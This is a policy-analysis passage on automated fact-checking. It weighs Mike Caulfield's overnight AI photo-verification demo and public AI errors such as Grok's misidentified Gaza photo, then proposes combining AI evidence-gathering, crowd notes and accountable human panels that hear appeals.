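Some people now expect AI to do most of the checking. In November 2026, Mike Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, ran his latest system overnight on 82 photos from X. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026), he called the results brilliant and predicted that by mid-2027 every fact-checker would be supervising a largely automated process.

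One photo supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez buying a video game as children in 2004. The system found an interview in which Gomez said they first met around 2009. It also identified the game's Xbox edition on a shelf, but that edition didn't come out until June 2005. Few human fact-checkers would have known the release date. The system also traced a picture of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress to a 2023 photo from a film set, in which he wore different clothes.

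This is a demonstration, not a controlled comparison. Caulfield judged the results himself, did not give the same photos to human fact-checkers, and did not report an error rate. Even if all 82 verdicts were right, the system's true error rate could plausibly be as high as 4%, or 400 mistakes in 10,000 checks. He also wrote that the output "requires human validation" and that many of the checks relied on older fact-checks. His evidence is much stronger for using AI to do research for fact-checkers than for removing them.

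AI systems have also made mistakes in public. In August 2025, AFP reported that Grok had wrongly identified the agency's recent photograph of a starving girl in Gaza as an old picture from Yemen. Columbia Journalism Review describes an AI-written note on X that contained a false claim about the "No Kings" protests against President Trump. A bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle, one of the most prolific contributors, wrote the note, and people shared screenshots of it before human raters had finished judging it.

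Neither these errors nor Caulfield's successes show how often AI is right. The R Street Institute's figures cover far more cases, but the AI and human writers in its data chose which posts to address. A controlled comparison would give the same new claims to AI alone, fact-checkers alone and fact-checkers with AI. Independent judges would then assess the verdicts without knowing who produced them. They would need time to investigate each disagreement, because the experts in the *NewsBench* study were sometimes wrong when an AI contradicted them.

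An AI fact-checker working alone gives affected people the least protection. A poster can argue with a chatbot, but a changed answer doesn't reach everyone who saw the old one. If the operator offers no appeal, nobody has to reconsider the verdict. In one experiment, Americans trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally, but that doesn't mean they would accept a verdict they couldn't contest.

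### Combining AI, crowds and panels

A platform could use AI to gather evidence, crowds to check ordinary claims, and panels to decide the most disputed or dangerous cases. This would match each method to the task where evidence of its effectiveness is strongest.

AI could search for earlier fact-checks, original photographs and relevant dates. To limit automation bias, it should give reviewers the sources but withhold its verdict until they have formed their own. This would work well for Caulfield's Xbox example, because a reviewer can confirm a release date in a minute.

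Crowd notes could handle claims that no panel has time to examine or that fall outside the fact-checkers' remit. The Board points out that fact-checkers never review the vast majority of posts in Meta's queue. Platforms could also use software to suggest adding a published note to copies of the same post, with a person confirming each match.

The algorithm already identifies many of the cases a panel should take. A note with dozens of ratings from only one side has attracted interest but not agreement, so more voting may not help. The panel would still have to be selective. If contributors proposed notes on 1,000 posts a day and X's past rates applied, about 877 would be waiting for ratings, and a panel that could judge 50 a day would cover about 6% of them. It should start with posts with large audiences that could cause serious harm, such as false medical advice or rumours during a riot,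 without waiting to see whether raters agree.

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network proposed a different combination, a "fast lane" inside Community Notes, in its comments to the Board. Meta could publish certified fact-checkers' notes automatically, give their ratings more weight or have them check each other's notes. Automatic publication would save the most time, but it would remove the agreement between people who usually disagree, which makes a note persuasive to both sides. Meta would need to show readers which notes came through the fast lane, or people who distrust fact-checkers might stop trusting the other notes too.

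The checks in a mixed system can also be less independent than they appear. If an AI finds a fact-check by PolitiFact, a contributor cites it in a note and a panel then consults both, a mistake by PolitiFact could pass through all three. The system should record where each piece of evidence originally came from. It would also have to keep paying for original reporting, because AI and volunteers can only cite investigations that someone has carried out.

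The panel could also hear appeals against notes, which posters could not make in Meta's system in March 2026. If all of Meta's 50,000 notes had appeared, there would have been roughly 100 a day. If posters appealed against one in ten, the panel would decide about ten cases a day, and an identifiable body would be accountable for each decision.
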